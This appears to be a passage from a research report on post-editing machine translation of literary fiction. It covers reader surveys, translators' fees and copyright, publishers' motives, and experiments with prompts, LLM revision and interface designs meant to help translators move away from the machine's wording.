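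Lay readers can therefore be sensitive to style too. But two people who read the same book agreed on which version they preferred overall in only 6 of 15 cases, compared with 64% of the individual passages. Overall impressions seem to be more personal than judgements of particular passages. This may partly explain why reviewers, who examined the Vonnegut translations passage by passage, agreed so well about them while the surveys gave mixed results.

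Readers can evidently feel that one text is better without knowing how either was made. After reading both versions, the readers correctly identified which one involved a machine in only 17 of 30 cases. In 28 cases, they believed that the version they preferred was the human one.

### Does a loss matter if nobody notices it?

Some people conclude from the surveys that a loss matters little if ordinary readers don't notice it. Publishers sell novels to people who will read them once, without a second translation to compare. If those people enjoy a post-edited thriller as much, it is hard to see how they have been harmed. The almost identical enjoyment scores for "Murder in the Mall" are the best support for this view. The Catalan results for Vonnegut count against it, at least for fiction that depends on style.

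Others reply that readers can't notice the loss of something they never saw. One person who read the raw Catalan translation of Vonnegut picked out "nobody in my shoes" as a sign that the text was a translation. The post-edited sentence, "Who would be happy in my place?", sounds natural, and nobody who read only that version could tell that it reversed Vonnegut's meaning. An Italian reader who finds "low-priced manual" in a translation of Atwood also has no reason to suspect that the original was an insult. Readers' comments can therefore help identify awkward phrases, but they rarely reveal missing jokes.

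This reply holds for comments but is weaker against the surveys, because a survey can detect a loss that no individual reader notices. The Catalan readers of the post-edited Vonnegut were less engaged even though they had not seen a better version. If the loss affects how absorbed readers are in a book, a large enough experiment should detect it. But the post-editing experiments so far have used two stories that each take half an hour or less to read, and a slight flatness that does no harm in 2,500 words might become tiresome over 300 pages.

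Readers may also notice an effect and blame the wrong person. One reader of the raw machine translation of Vonnegut found the phrases disconnected, but couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad translation or the surreal story. A reader who finds a post-edited novel flat could just as easily decide that the author is dull.

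## How much do pay and deadlines limit the translator's choice?

A post-editor may know how to improve a sentence but leave it unchanged because nobody is paying for the improvement. If that is the usual reason machine wording stays in the final text, better pay would solve most of the problem, and the machine draft itself would do little harm.

### "A passable translation"

One of the six editors whom Dorst and colleagues interviewed in Leiden said that post-editing usually saves them time, but that "it's not my best work". This editor said clients get "a passable translation" that most people wouldn't consider bad, but thought such texts could do with another round of revision and would prefer to do one. Another editor said that for a lower fee they would "only focus on the vocabulary" and let somebody else do the full edit.

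Both translators were talking about commercial work. The researchers paid them for the experiment, and there the one who usually delivers "passable" text was among those who edited most heavily. Both also shared the group's complaint about limited creativity, so poor pay and a shortage of ideas can evidently affect the same translator.

### What clients pay

In autumn 2023 CEATL, the umbrella body for literary translators' associations in Europe, asked translators about post-editing. Clients had offered such work to 152 of the 1,497 who answered. In CEATL's *AI Survey for individual literary translators* (2024), 100 of the 152 compared the fee with what they usually earn:

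| Fee for post-editing | Translators |
|---|---|
| Significantly more than usual | 1 |
| The usual fee | 14 |
| 75–99% of the usual fee | 4 |
| 50–74% | 18 |
| 25–49% | 32 |
| Less than 25% | 25 |
| No fee | 6 |

Of the 100 translators, 63 reported less than half their usual fee, or nothing. The question covered both offers and payments, so some of the lowest figures may be offers that translators turned down. In its summary, CEATL (2024) adds that most of those who had post-edited found it as much work as translating without a machine, or more.

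Facchini (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, reports some results of a survey CEATL ran in January 2026. Around a third of the 1,785 respondents had received offers of post-editing, compared with a tenth in 2023. Most of them declined. Nearly three-quarters of those who accepted earned less than they would have for an ordinary translation, though clients expected the same quality, according to CEATL's president, Francesca Novajra.

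Translators who had bad experiences may have been more willing to respond, and 62% of the respondents in 2023 had a very negative attitude to post-editing. But people can report their fees more reliably than how constrained they feel.

### What a discount does to hourly pay

One of the people whom Guerberof-Arenas and Toral interviewed about the Vonnegut story feared that publishers would one day say that the machine does 30% of the work, "so we will take off 30% of your rate". If a translator earns a fixed amount per word, such a cut leaves hourly pay unchanged only if the draft saves 30% of the time. The table applies it, and a cut of half, to the average working times from two experiments:

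| Translators | Time for post-editing, as a share of time from scratch | Hourly pay after a 30% cut | Hourly pay after a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warbreaker*, Catalan | 73% | −5% | −32% |
| Vonnegut, Catalan | 84% | −17% | −41% |
| Vonnegut, Dutch | 116% | −40% | −57% |

Even the *Warbreaker* translators, who saved more than a quarter of their time, would earn slightly less per hour if their rate were cut by 30%. The Dutch pair would have to finish a paragraph in about 165 seconds instead of 274 to earn as much per hour as they do when translating from scratch. The easiest way to speed up is to accept more of the machine's draft, so a lower rate can cause the behaviour that translators blame on the machine's wording.

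Clients may also overestimate how much time the machine draft saves. Both pairs typed less than half as much when they post-edited, so a publisher who set the fee by the number of keystrokes would see a large saving, even though the translators hadn't saved much time. These timings come from experiments, and Kolb warns that research settings may skew such results.

### Deadlines and instructions

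There is much less information about deadlines than about pay. CEATL's published results from 2023 cover fees and workload but not how much time clients allow. A report from ITI, the British Institute of Translation and Interpreting, mentions falling rates and growing time pressure, but it covers translators in general.

The Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning (VBK) announced in 2024 that it would use AI to translate some commercial fiction. A spokesperson said "There will be one editing phase," a statement that *Are Translators Necessary?* (Latin American Literature Today, 2025) quotes and mocks. One phase could include several readings, but if it means a single pass, the editor has little chance to return to a pun a week later.

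Instructions also affect how much an editor changes. In the Nuanxed job, according to Kolb, the post-editor seems to have been responsible mainly for correcting the machine's errors, and the reviser for making the Dutch readable. The reviser made the bigger changes despite also starting from a finished Dutch text, so having such a text on the screen doesn't in itself stop people from rewriting it. Editors may do what they understand their job to be. But the reviser also had some advantages, such as coming to the text fresh and reading it without constantly checking the English.

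### Can a translator say no?

Translators can refuse post-editing, and many do. In CEATL's 2023 survey, 43% of translators who had been offered such work had never accepted it, and another 36% had accepted only once or twice. Refusing is harder for someone who doesn't know that the job is post-editing. Of the 152, 17% said clients had never made clear that the text was machine-translated, and 15% said clients had done so only occasionally. A translator who thinks a colleague wrote the draft may hesitate to rewrite it and can't ask for a fee that reflects the extra work.

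It is also harder to refuse a job when there is less work. Nearly 30% of the translators in the 2026 survey said AI had left them with fewer assignments, although around half saw no change. In Britain, 36% of translators in a 2024 Society of Authors survey said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income, according to Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation*.

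A translator who takes a post-editing job can still delete the machine's suggestion and start again. But if the job pays half the usual fee, they would then be translating from scratch at that rate.

Low fees may also change who does the work. Ana Guerberof Arenas, who worked on the Vonnegut experiment, told the University of Groningen (2025) that top translators have little wish to correct poor machine translations, especially when companies want to pay even less than rates that were "already shockingly low". If the best translators decline, post-edited books will get worse even if neither the machine's wording nor the deadline constrains the people who edit them. Experiments in which the same people translate from scratch and post-edit exclude this effect, so they could underestimate how much worse published post-edited books are.

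### Who owns the wording?

A translator's pay can also depend on whether the law treats them as an author. Copyright protects a translation separately from the original. DeepL's German version of the Isherwood novel still contains Isherwood's story and characters, so it isn't free for anyone to publish. It is uncertain whether Oeser, as the post-editor, has rights in the German wording.

In 2023, Kristiina Taivalkoski-Shilov and Maarit Koponen argued, as Dorst and colleagues summarise it, that authorship will depend on how much of the machine's output remains and how much originality the editor's changes add. They don't mention a percentage that would decide authorship.

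The general law on originality doesn't set one either. In the European Union, copyright protects a text only if it is "the author's own intellectual creation". The Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even an eleven-word extract could qualify. In the United States, the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright can protect a person's creative changes to machine-generated material, but not the material itself, and it decides case by case.

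Under the American approach, Oeser would have no copyright claim to "Solange ich nüchtern war, schmollte ich", which he kept unchanged from DeepL. He replaced DeepL's "dickstimmig" with "mit schwerer Zunge", but that is a common German idiom and would probably be too slight to protect by itself. His claim would rest on the many such choices he made throughout the novel, and it should be strong because he rebuilt almost every sentence.

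Edit rate is also a poor measure of originality, because it counts every correction, including those that leave no room for choice. If the machine uses the wrong verb and only one verb is right, replacing it shows competence but hardly any originality. An editor who corrects only errors, as instructed, will therefore have the weakest claim to authorship. A client who orders a light edit to save money may also find the text harder to protect by copyright.

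Copyright in machine-assisted translations was still an open question in China in June 2026. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports that Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, asked at the city's book fair whether translations made by "AI plus human" have copyright, and by what standard. Peng also asked who should get permission from the original author's side before a machine translates a protected book.

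In the invitation to its 2026 survey, CEATL argues that the term "post-editing" implies that the machine has already produced a literary translation, and suggests "reworking" or "adaptation" instead. These words make the editor sound more like an author, though a court would look at what the person changed.

A contract can promise a translator credit and royalties whatever the courts decide about copyright. The Authors Guild's *PEN America on the State of Literary Translation* describes the contract as the place where pay, copyright, credit and protection from AI are settled. The Guild, an American writers' organisation, publishes a model contract for literary translators, but a translator still needs enough bargaining power to get a publisher to sign it.

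### The publishers' case

Publishers and the companies that sell AI translation argue that it makes more books available. GlobeScribe's founders say their service makes translation "a viable option for a much broader range of fiction" (Guardian, quoted in Macken, 2026, *Merging Art and Algorithms*). They also say that AI could help professional translators "increase their productivity and output" and isn't meant to replace them (American Translators Association, *AI translation service launched for fiction writers and publishers prompts dismay*).

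The cost of a translation shows why this argument appeals to publishers. American literary translators in a 2022 survey earned an average of 13 cents a word, according to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*. At that rate, the 68,762-word novel in the Nuanxed job would cost about $8,900 to translate. If a publisher kept $3 from each copy after other costs (an invented figure), it would have to sell almost 3,000 copies to pay the translator, but only half as many if it paid half the fee. Some novels will sell enough copies to cover the half fee but not the full one.

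VBK's plan fits the argument fairly well. It covered fewer than ten titles, all commercial fiction whose English rights nobody had bought, and the publisher said it would ask the authors for permission. Without machine translation, these books might well not appear in English. Some professionals in the Vonnegut study thought a machine translation was better than none, for example in Catalan, while others worried that a poor one would misrepresent the author.

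The argument is much weaker for Harlequin, whose romances already had human translators in France. In December 2025, the French literary translators' association (ATLF) and En chair et en os ("in the flesh"), a collective that campaigns for human translation, accused Harlequin's French branch of switching to AI in *Bradage de la traduction, plan social invisible*. They alleged that it was ending its translators' contracts and giving the work to an agency called Fluent Planet.

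HarperCollins France, which owns the imprint, replied that it was "conducting tests" with the agency, whose "experienced translators" use AI tools for part of their work. According to Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026), it added that no Harlequin series had been translated by machine alone. This answers a charge of publishing raw machine translation, but in its reply the company did not say how much the translators earn or how freely they can rewrite. The two French groups objected to a logic of "good enough", which they translated as "qualité passable". The editor in Leiden used almost the same word for what clients get at the usual fee.

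Some publishers don't want machine drafts. *„Na, rájössz-e, hogy milyen hülyeséget válaszoltam?* (Illényi, 2026) reports that publishers in Hungary forbid translators to leave a literary translation entirely to AI.

### Separating pay from the draft

To find out how much of the problem comes from pay, researchers would have to vary the fee and the draft independently. The two explanations predict different results:

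| Test | If pay is the main cause | If the draft is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the full fee and allow ample time for both methods | Post-edited texts become as free as translations from scratch | Post-edited texts remain closer to the machine's wording |
| Halve the fee for both methods | Both kinds of text become flatter | The gap remains much the same as at full pay |
| Offer post-editors extra money to improve phrases they kept | They quickly find better ones | They struggle to find any |

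No experiment described so far varied the fee, but a large gap in creativity remained even though the translators who post-edited GPT-4o's drafts received the full rate. In the Vonnegut experiment, the Dutch translators took longer to post-edit than to translate from scratch, so rushing alone can't explain why they kept the machine's wording.

Even if post-editing and translating from scratch earn the same fixed fee, translators still gain by finishing early. This is easier for a post-editor, who could stop after the first correction because the draft already covers the whole story. Paying by the hour would remove this temptation, though it might encourage people to work slowly.

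Recordings of translators thinking aloud can also help show whether pay or deadlines affected a choice, because an editor who decides that a better word isn't worth the effort may well say so. The post-editors who kept "Scheinwerfer" in the Hemingway story said nothing like this. They were also new to post-editing, so they can't have learned to accept such words in badly paid jobs.

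## What helps translators depart from the proposal?

If better pay isn't enough to free translators from the machine's wording, it might help to change their training, the draft itself, when it appears, or the software that displays it. There is some evidence on each, but most tests of new tools measured speed and accuracy rather than creativity or style.

### Training

A course could teach post-editors to recognise over-literal phrases they would otherwise accept, so that they look for alternatives more often. It could also convince them that they are allowed to rewrite the draft. It would probably help someone less if they are already looking for another phrase and can't find one.

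*Does training in post-editing affect creativity?* followed 11 master's students in Groningen and Leiden through a course in translation technology. In the first and last weeks, they worked on three chapters from Hemingway's *In Our Time*, none longer than 186 words. Each time, they translated one chapter into Dutch from scratch and post-edited DeepL's drafts of the other two. A professional literary translator reviewed the results, which carried invented names so she couldn't tell which came from before the course.

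The students made creative shifts in 130 of 550 units before the course (23.6%) and 145 of 550 afterwards (26.4%), a difference that could easily be chance. These figures combine translation from scratch with post-editing, so they don't show whether the students moved further from DeepL's wording. The method mattered more than the course, as across both weeks the students made shifts in 29.6% of the units they translated from scratch and 22.5% of those they post-edited.

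The students' errors in post-editing increased after the course, though not significantly. They may have been taking more risks, since the reviewer found errors in 230 of the 275 shifts (84%) but in only 15% of the solutions that reproduced the English idea or image. Some students may also have rushed, because the second assignment fell on the last day of the course and didn't count towards their grade.

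In their essays, several students described feeling freer. One wrote, "I think I edited a bit more freely than before". Another had merged repetitive sentences and split long ones. The reviewer marked many such changes as errors, because sentence length is important to Hemingway's style. A course that encourages students to depart from the draft therefore also has to teach them when to keep it.

The experiment had no comparison group, and everyone post-edited one of the chapters twice, so even a clear improvement might have come from practice. The course lasted only a few weeks, and afterwards one student still kept phrases that they "would perhaps not have chosen" themselves.

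The results of the Turkish subtitling students suggest that practice in writing may help more than practice in editing. *Creative skills development* (Guerberof-Arenas and Asimakoulas, 2024) describes a writing module for translators that trains them to come up with many solutions and to choose the one that suits the context. A translator with more solutions to draw on should get stuck less often, but it is not yet known whether graduates of such a module post-edit more freely.

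### Asking for a freer draft

A freer machine draft wouldn't stop post-editors from staying close to it, but they would be working from a better text. An editor who accepts the first adequate version would be accepting a less literal one. The finished text might then score higher for creativity without sounding any more like the translator.

Du, Guerberof Arenas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising ChatGPT for creativity in literary translation*, tried to get such a draft from GPT-4o. They used the Vonnegut story again and compared three prompts. The first only asked for a translation, the second added that the text was a science fiction story by Kurt Vonnegut, and the third was "Translate the following text into [language] creatively".

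The researchers also varied how much of the story the model received at once and its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. For each language, one person scored 54 units of creative potential without knowing which setting had produced the text. The table compares the prompts under the settings that had worked best in that language when the researchers chose them:

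| Creativity score | Plain prompt | Author and genre | "Creatively" | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 6.1 | 3.7 | 20.7 | 50 |
| Chinese | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 | – |
| Spanish | −11.0 | −18.3 | −3.5 | 40 |
| Catalan | −25.8 | −26.5 | −26.2 | 40 |

Asking for creativity helped most in Dutch, where the "creatively" prompt scored 20.7 when the model translated the story paragraph by paragraph. The plain prompt scored between 3.9 and 9.8 in three runs done the same way, so the improvement is probably more than random variation. When the model received the whole story at once, the plain prompt scored −6.7. The Chinese improvement is too small to mean much. Mentioning Vonnegut and science fiction lowered the score in all four languages.

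Even the best Dutch machine draft had only 18 creative shifts, compared with 29 in the professional translation, and it had three times as many error points. The exact gap is uncertain because professional literary translators marked the human versions while members of the research team marked the machine versions, and the two groups may not have been equally strict.

The best Catalan result, −17.0, came from an earlier run with the plain prompt and the whole story. In that run, GPT-4o translated all 14 of Vonnegut's nicknames for the gas chambers, such as "Easy-go". When the researchers repeated the request at a temperature of zero, the model left them all in English. Du and colleagues wonder how a translator can save time if finding a good draft takes so many attempts.

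These results don't support James Hadley's advice to write prompts of hundreds of words. *Prompting ChatGPT for Translation* (2024) also found that a basic prompt worked better than one with the information in a typical translation brief, though telling the model to act as a translator worked best of the three. Both studies used models that are now old, and Hadley's advice may suit newer ones.

*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) tested current models on texts containing memes. The models made good use of an analysis of a difficult passage when given one, but they were worse at finding such passages and identifying what made them difficult. If this is also true of fiction, translators could mark and explain the puns before asking for a draft. They would then have to read the original closely before seeing any machine translation, which post-editors often don't do.

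None of this research included post-editors. In the later study, professionals post-edited drafts that GPT-4o had produced from a detailed prompt for a creative translation, but the results still fell short of their translations from scratch.

### Letting a model revise the draft first

Another way to improve the draft is to have a language model post-edit it before the translator does. Macken (2024), in *Machine Translation Meets Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the same DeepL drafts of the three Novak stories that professional literary translators had post-edited. She then classified ChatGPT's edits and those of the three most experienced professionals for each story. These are the totals for all three stories:

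| Type of edit | ChatGPT | Average professional |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 229 | 174 |
| Replaced a word with a synonym | 64 | 23 |
| Changed the structure of a sentence | 10 | 13 |
| Corrected an error in the draft | 41 | 37 |
| Made the translation worse | 15 | 3 |

ChatGPT made more changes even though it was prompted not to edit a translation that was already faithful in meaning and style. Many of these changes only swapped one word for another, which makes the vocabulary more varied but barely changes the rhythm. But an automatic comparison of grammar suggests that ChatGPT changed more than the average professional in two of the stories.

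Some changes damaged the meaning. DeepL translated "In the end, this one wasn't for her" literally, which made no sense in Dutch. ChatGPT added the Dutch word for "place", which changed the meaning to the place not being for her.

In Macken's table, ChatGPT made slightly more corrections in total than the professionals, but they were a smaller share of its edits (18% compared with 21%). Macken's conclusion that ChatGPT corrected fewer errors is therefore true only as a share of edits. Kosters, van Egdom and Declercq (2024), in *Can make mistakes*, also found that prompting ChatGPT to revise a machine translation helps somewhat, but unevenly, especially with literature.

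Models can also receive much more specific instructions. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) includes a revision prompt with questions about metaphor, alliteration, rhythm and tone, and about whether the translation can make up for a lost effect. A draft revised this way might already contain some of the compensation that post-editors find hard to add.

Macken suggests that people try working on drafts that a model has revised. This could backfire, because translators tend to start looking for alternatives when something is plainly wrong, as with the ungrammatical "le plebe" in the Atwood translation. A model that removes the obvious mistakes but leaves many of the merely acceptable phrases would give them fewer reasons to look for alternatives.

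### Translating first and consulting the machine afterwards

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral tested translators who saw the machine's version before they could think of their own. They point out that nobody knows what would happen if translators wrote a first draft and then saw the machine's version as an alternative.

Translators who draft before seeing the machine's version have to look for their own solution, so the machine can't prime or anchor their first draft. They may become attached to that draft instead, but its habits and rhythms are at least their own. The machine's version could then suggest something they might not have thought of, which is what participants in the Vonnegut study liked about it.

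Searches found no experiment that tests this order with translators. The closest is a writing experiment reported in *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people recruited online had to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others could use it only after saving at least three ideas of their own.

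The wording of participants who began alone overlapped less with the AI's than the wording of those who had the AI from the start. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the averages were 0.65 and 0.90. Participants who began alone also felt more autonomy and more ownership of the result.

Some of this difference comes from the study's design. The people who began alone wrote three ideas before they could see any of the AI's, so those ideas could resemble the AI's only by coincidence. Still, the remedy is supposed to work this way, and the difference suggests that people don't simply discard their own ideas once they see the AI's. According to the abstract, starting alone also increased the number of ideas, but that difference was only marginal (p = 0.063).

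The experiment doesn't show that the ideas were better, and writing arguments about jellyfish stings requires little attention to style. Qin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which seeing examples early improved creativity.

A translation program could easily copy the locked button by hiding the machine's version of a paragraph until the translator has saved a draft. But the people who began alone took about 24% longer, and the extra time might be greater in translation. A translator who drafts a whole novel first has already done most of the work that post-editing is meant to save. Oeser's plan to use machine translation only for spot checks is similar. Drafting first may suit a translator who wants ideas from the machine, but it does little to lower a publisher's costs.

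### What translators want from a tool

In interviews for the Vonnegut study, the four translators and five reviewers all wanted a person to control the tool, not just fix errors. Several of their wishes were for routine checks, such as catching a skipped line, a wrong number or a misspelt name. They also mentioned help with terminology and a good database of natural expressions.

Other requests addressed literal wording. One person wanted "something that detects when you're being maybe too literal", and another wanted warnings about certain sentence structures. Someone asked for a tool that would learn from corrections, so they wouldn't have to make the same one 300 times. One described a screen with the source text and the translation side by side, "so with no proposals".

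With most of these features, the translator would write and the machine would check the writing, which reverses their roles in post-editing.

### Several suggestions instead of one

A translator who sees only one finished sentence may treat it as the answer. Several versions would make it obvious that there is a choice, and one might help a translator who is stuck. Kolb describes two kinds of interactive translation program. One offers alternatives for a word or phrase and updates the rest of the text when the translator clicks on one. The other suggests completions as the translator types.

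Either could help with rhythm. In Novak's sentence about the shops, an editor who wanted "waar" ("where") instead of DeepL's "die" ("that") had to rewrite the rest of the clause. A program that rewrote it automatically would make the change much easier to try. If the translator types the opening, the machine has to continue a sentence whose structure the translator has begun to decide.

Research on other creative tasks is less encouraging about long lists of alternatives. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people thought of unusual uses for objects. Some saw seven AI ideas in each round, but the list did not strongly affect how original their own ideas were. They submitted nearly two fewer ideas than they had been shown, perhaps because they preferred to think of their own.

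*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) describes designers who moved away from the example in their instructions but produced sketches that clearly copied the AI's images, which the researchers call *fixation displacement*. Translators who choose among three machine versions might likewise abandon the first and then fixate on the third. If all three come from the same model, they may also share the same stylistic tendencies.

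Suggestions could also look less finished. *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on a sketching tool for designers, discusses making AI images less detailed to reduce fixation. The equivalent for translators might be a rough draft like Hahn's, with two possible words separated by a slash. The translator would have to choose between them before the sentence could be printed. None of these experiments involved translation, so this is only an analogy.

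### Highlighting doubtful words

Highlighting might make translators stop at a word they would otherwise read past. This could prompt them to search for an alternative, though it doesn't supply one.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested it with 24 professional translators who post-edited medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights. Others saw words that a trained program considered wrong, words that the translation system itself had been unsure about, or words that at least two of three other professionals had changed. This is how much of the text the translators edited:

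| Highlighted words | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% |
| Changed by other professionals | 12% | 10% |
| Translation system unsure | 13% | 11% |
| Marked by a trained program | 16% | 9% |

Highlighting more than doubled the amount of editing in Italian, but Dutch translators edited about a third less with highlights than without. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may be involved, but each figure comes from only three people, so personal habits could matter a lot. In both languages, translators left most of the highlighted text unchanged.

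The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, for example by reversing the meaning of a sentence. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of these than those who didn't. A program that checks only the machine's draft couldn't have caught the missing "not" in the Catalan post-edit of Vonnegut, because the post-editor introduced that mistake.

Highlights didn't consistently make people faster, and most translators didn't find them useful. One called them "more of an eye distraction".

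The experiment measured speed, edits and quality, not creativity. Its highlights mostly marked likely errors, whereas the phrases that make a post-edited novel flat are usually correct. A program that looks for errors would probably not mark "Scheinwerfer" in the Hemingway story. The highlights based on other professionals' edits come closer to what a literary translator might need, because people also change phrases they merely dislike. But producing those highlights requires three people to post-edit the text first.

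Highlighting doubtful words could even make the problem worse, because a tired translator may assume that all the other words are fine.

### Assistants for separate tasks

In *CHORUS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a program in which seven AI assistants comment on the same draft. Each deals with one aspect, such as accuracy, terminology, fluency or style, and the translator decides which suggestions to use. Before designing it, they interviewed six professionals, one of whom complained that a chatbot "often rewrites everything at once". With separate suggestions, a translator can accept a correction without also accepting a new style.

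The program also records the translator's edits, estimates how much effort each one took, and includes the five that took the most as examples in later requests to the model. This comes close to the wished-for tool that learns from corrections. Oeser, for instance, keeps replacing "warum" with "weshalb", so the model might start suggesting "weshalb" itself and thus adapt to the translator's style.

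Thirty licensed translators used CHORUS to translate single English sentences, some of them literary, into Chinese. They finished 34% faster than with GPT-5.3 in a chat window and reported a lower workload. Many said that the suggestions increasingly reflected their own preferences.

The translations also scored higher on the automatic measures BLEU and COMET, but these are poor evidence of creativity. BLEU counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version, so an original solution usually lowers the score. COMET proved unreliable in the study of GPT-4o's drafts. Wang and colleagues didn't count creative shifts or measure whether the finished texts kept each translator's style.

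In both conditions, translators started with a finished draft by GPT-5.3. CHORUS therefore changes how people revise, but it doesn't let them think of their own sentence before they see the machine's. The time savings were among the largest for literary sentences, which could mean the assistants removed tedious work or that translators spent less time looking for better solutions. Working on isolated sentences also leaves out much of what makes a novel coherent.

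### A checker without proposals

The person who wanted no proposals and the one who wanted warnings about literal wording could use the same program. It would show no proposals during drafting, then mark passages that follow the original too closely. This could also help translators who work from scratch, since the source text primes them too.

Part of the technology exists, since a program could apply the deliteralization study's automatic measures of literalness to a translator's draft. Teachers have also begun to use AI for feedback. *Interacting with AI in Creative Translation Teaching* (Greaves and Rangheard, 2025) describes a university course in which students assess their own work using a program that compares texts across languages. The course is meant to help them develop their own style.

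The translator would have to make the final decision about anything a checker flags. A program may flag a translation that repeats Hemingway's three good-byes as too literal, even when the repetition is right. A language model could make the opposite mistake and mark inventive solutions as errors, as GPT-5.2 did. If translators followed such warnings, they would remove some of their best ideas.
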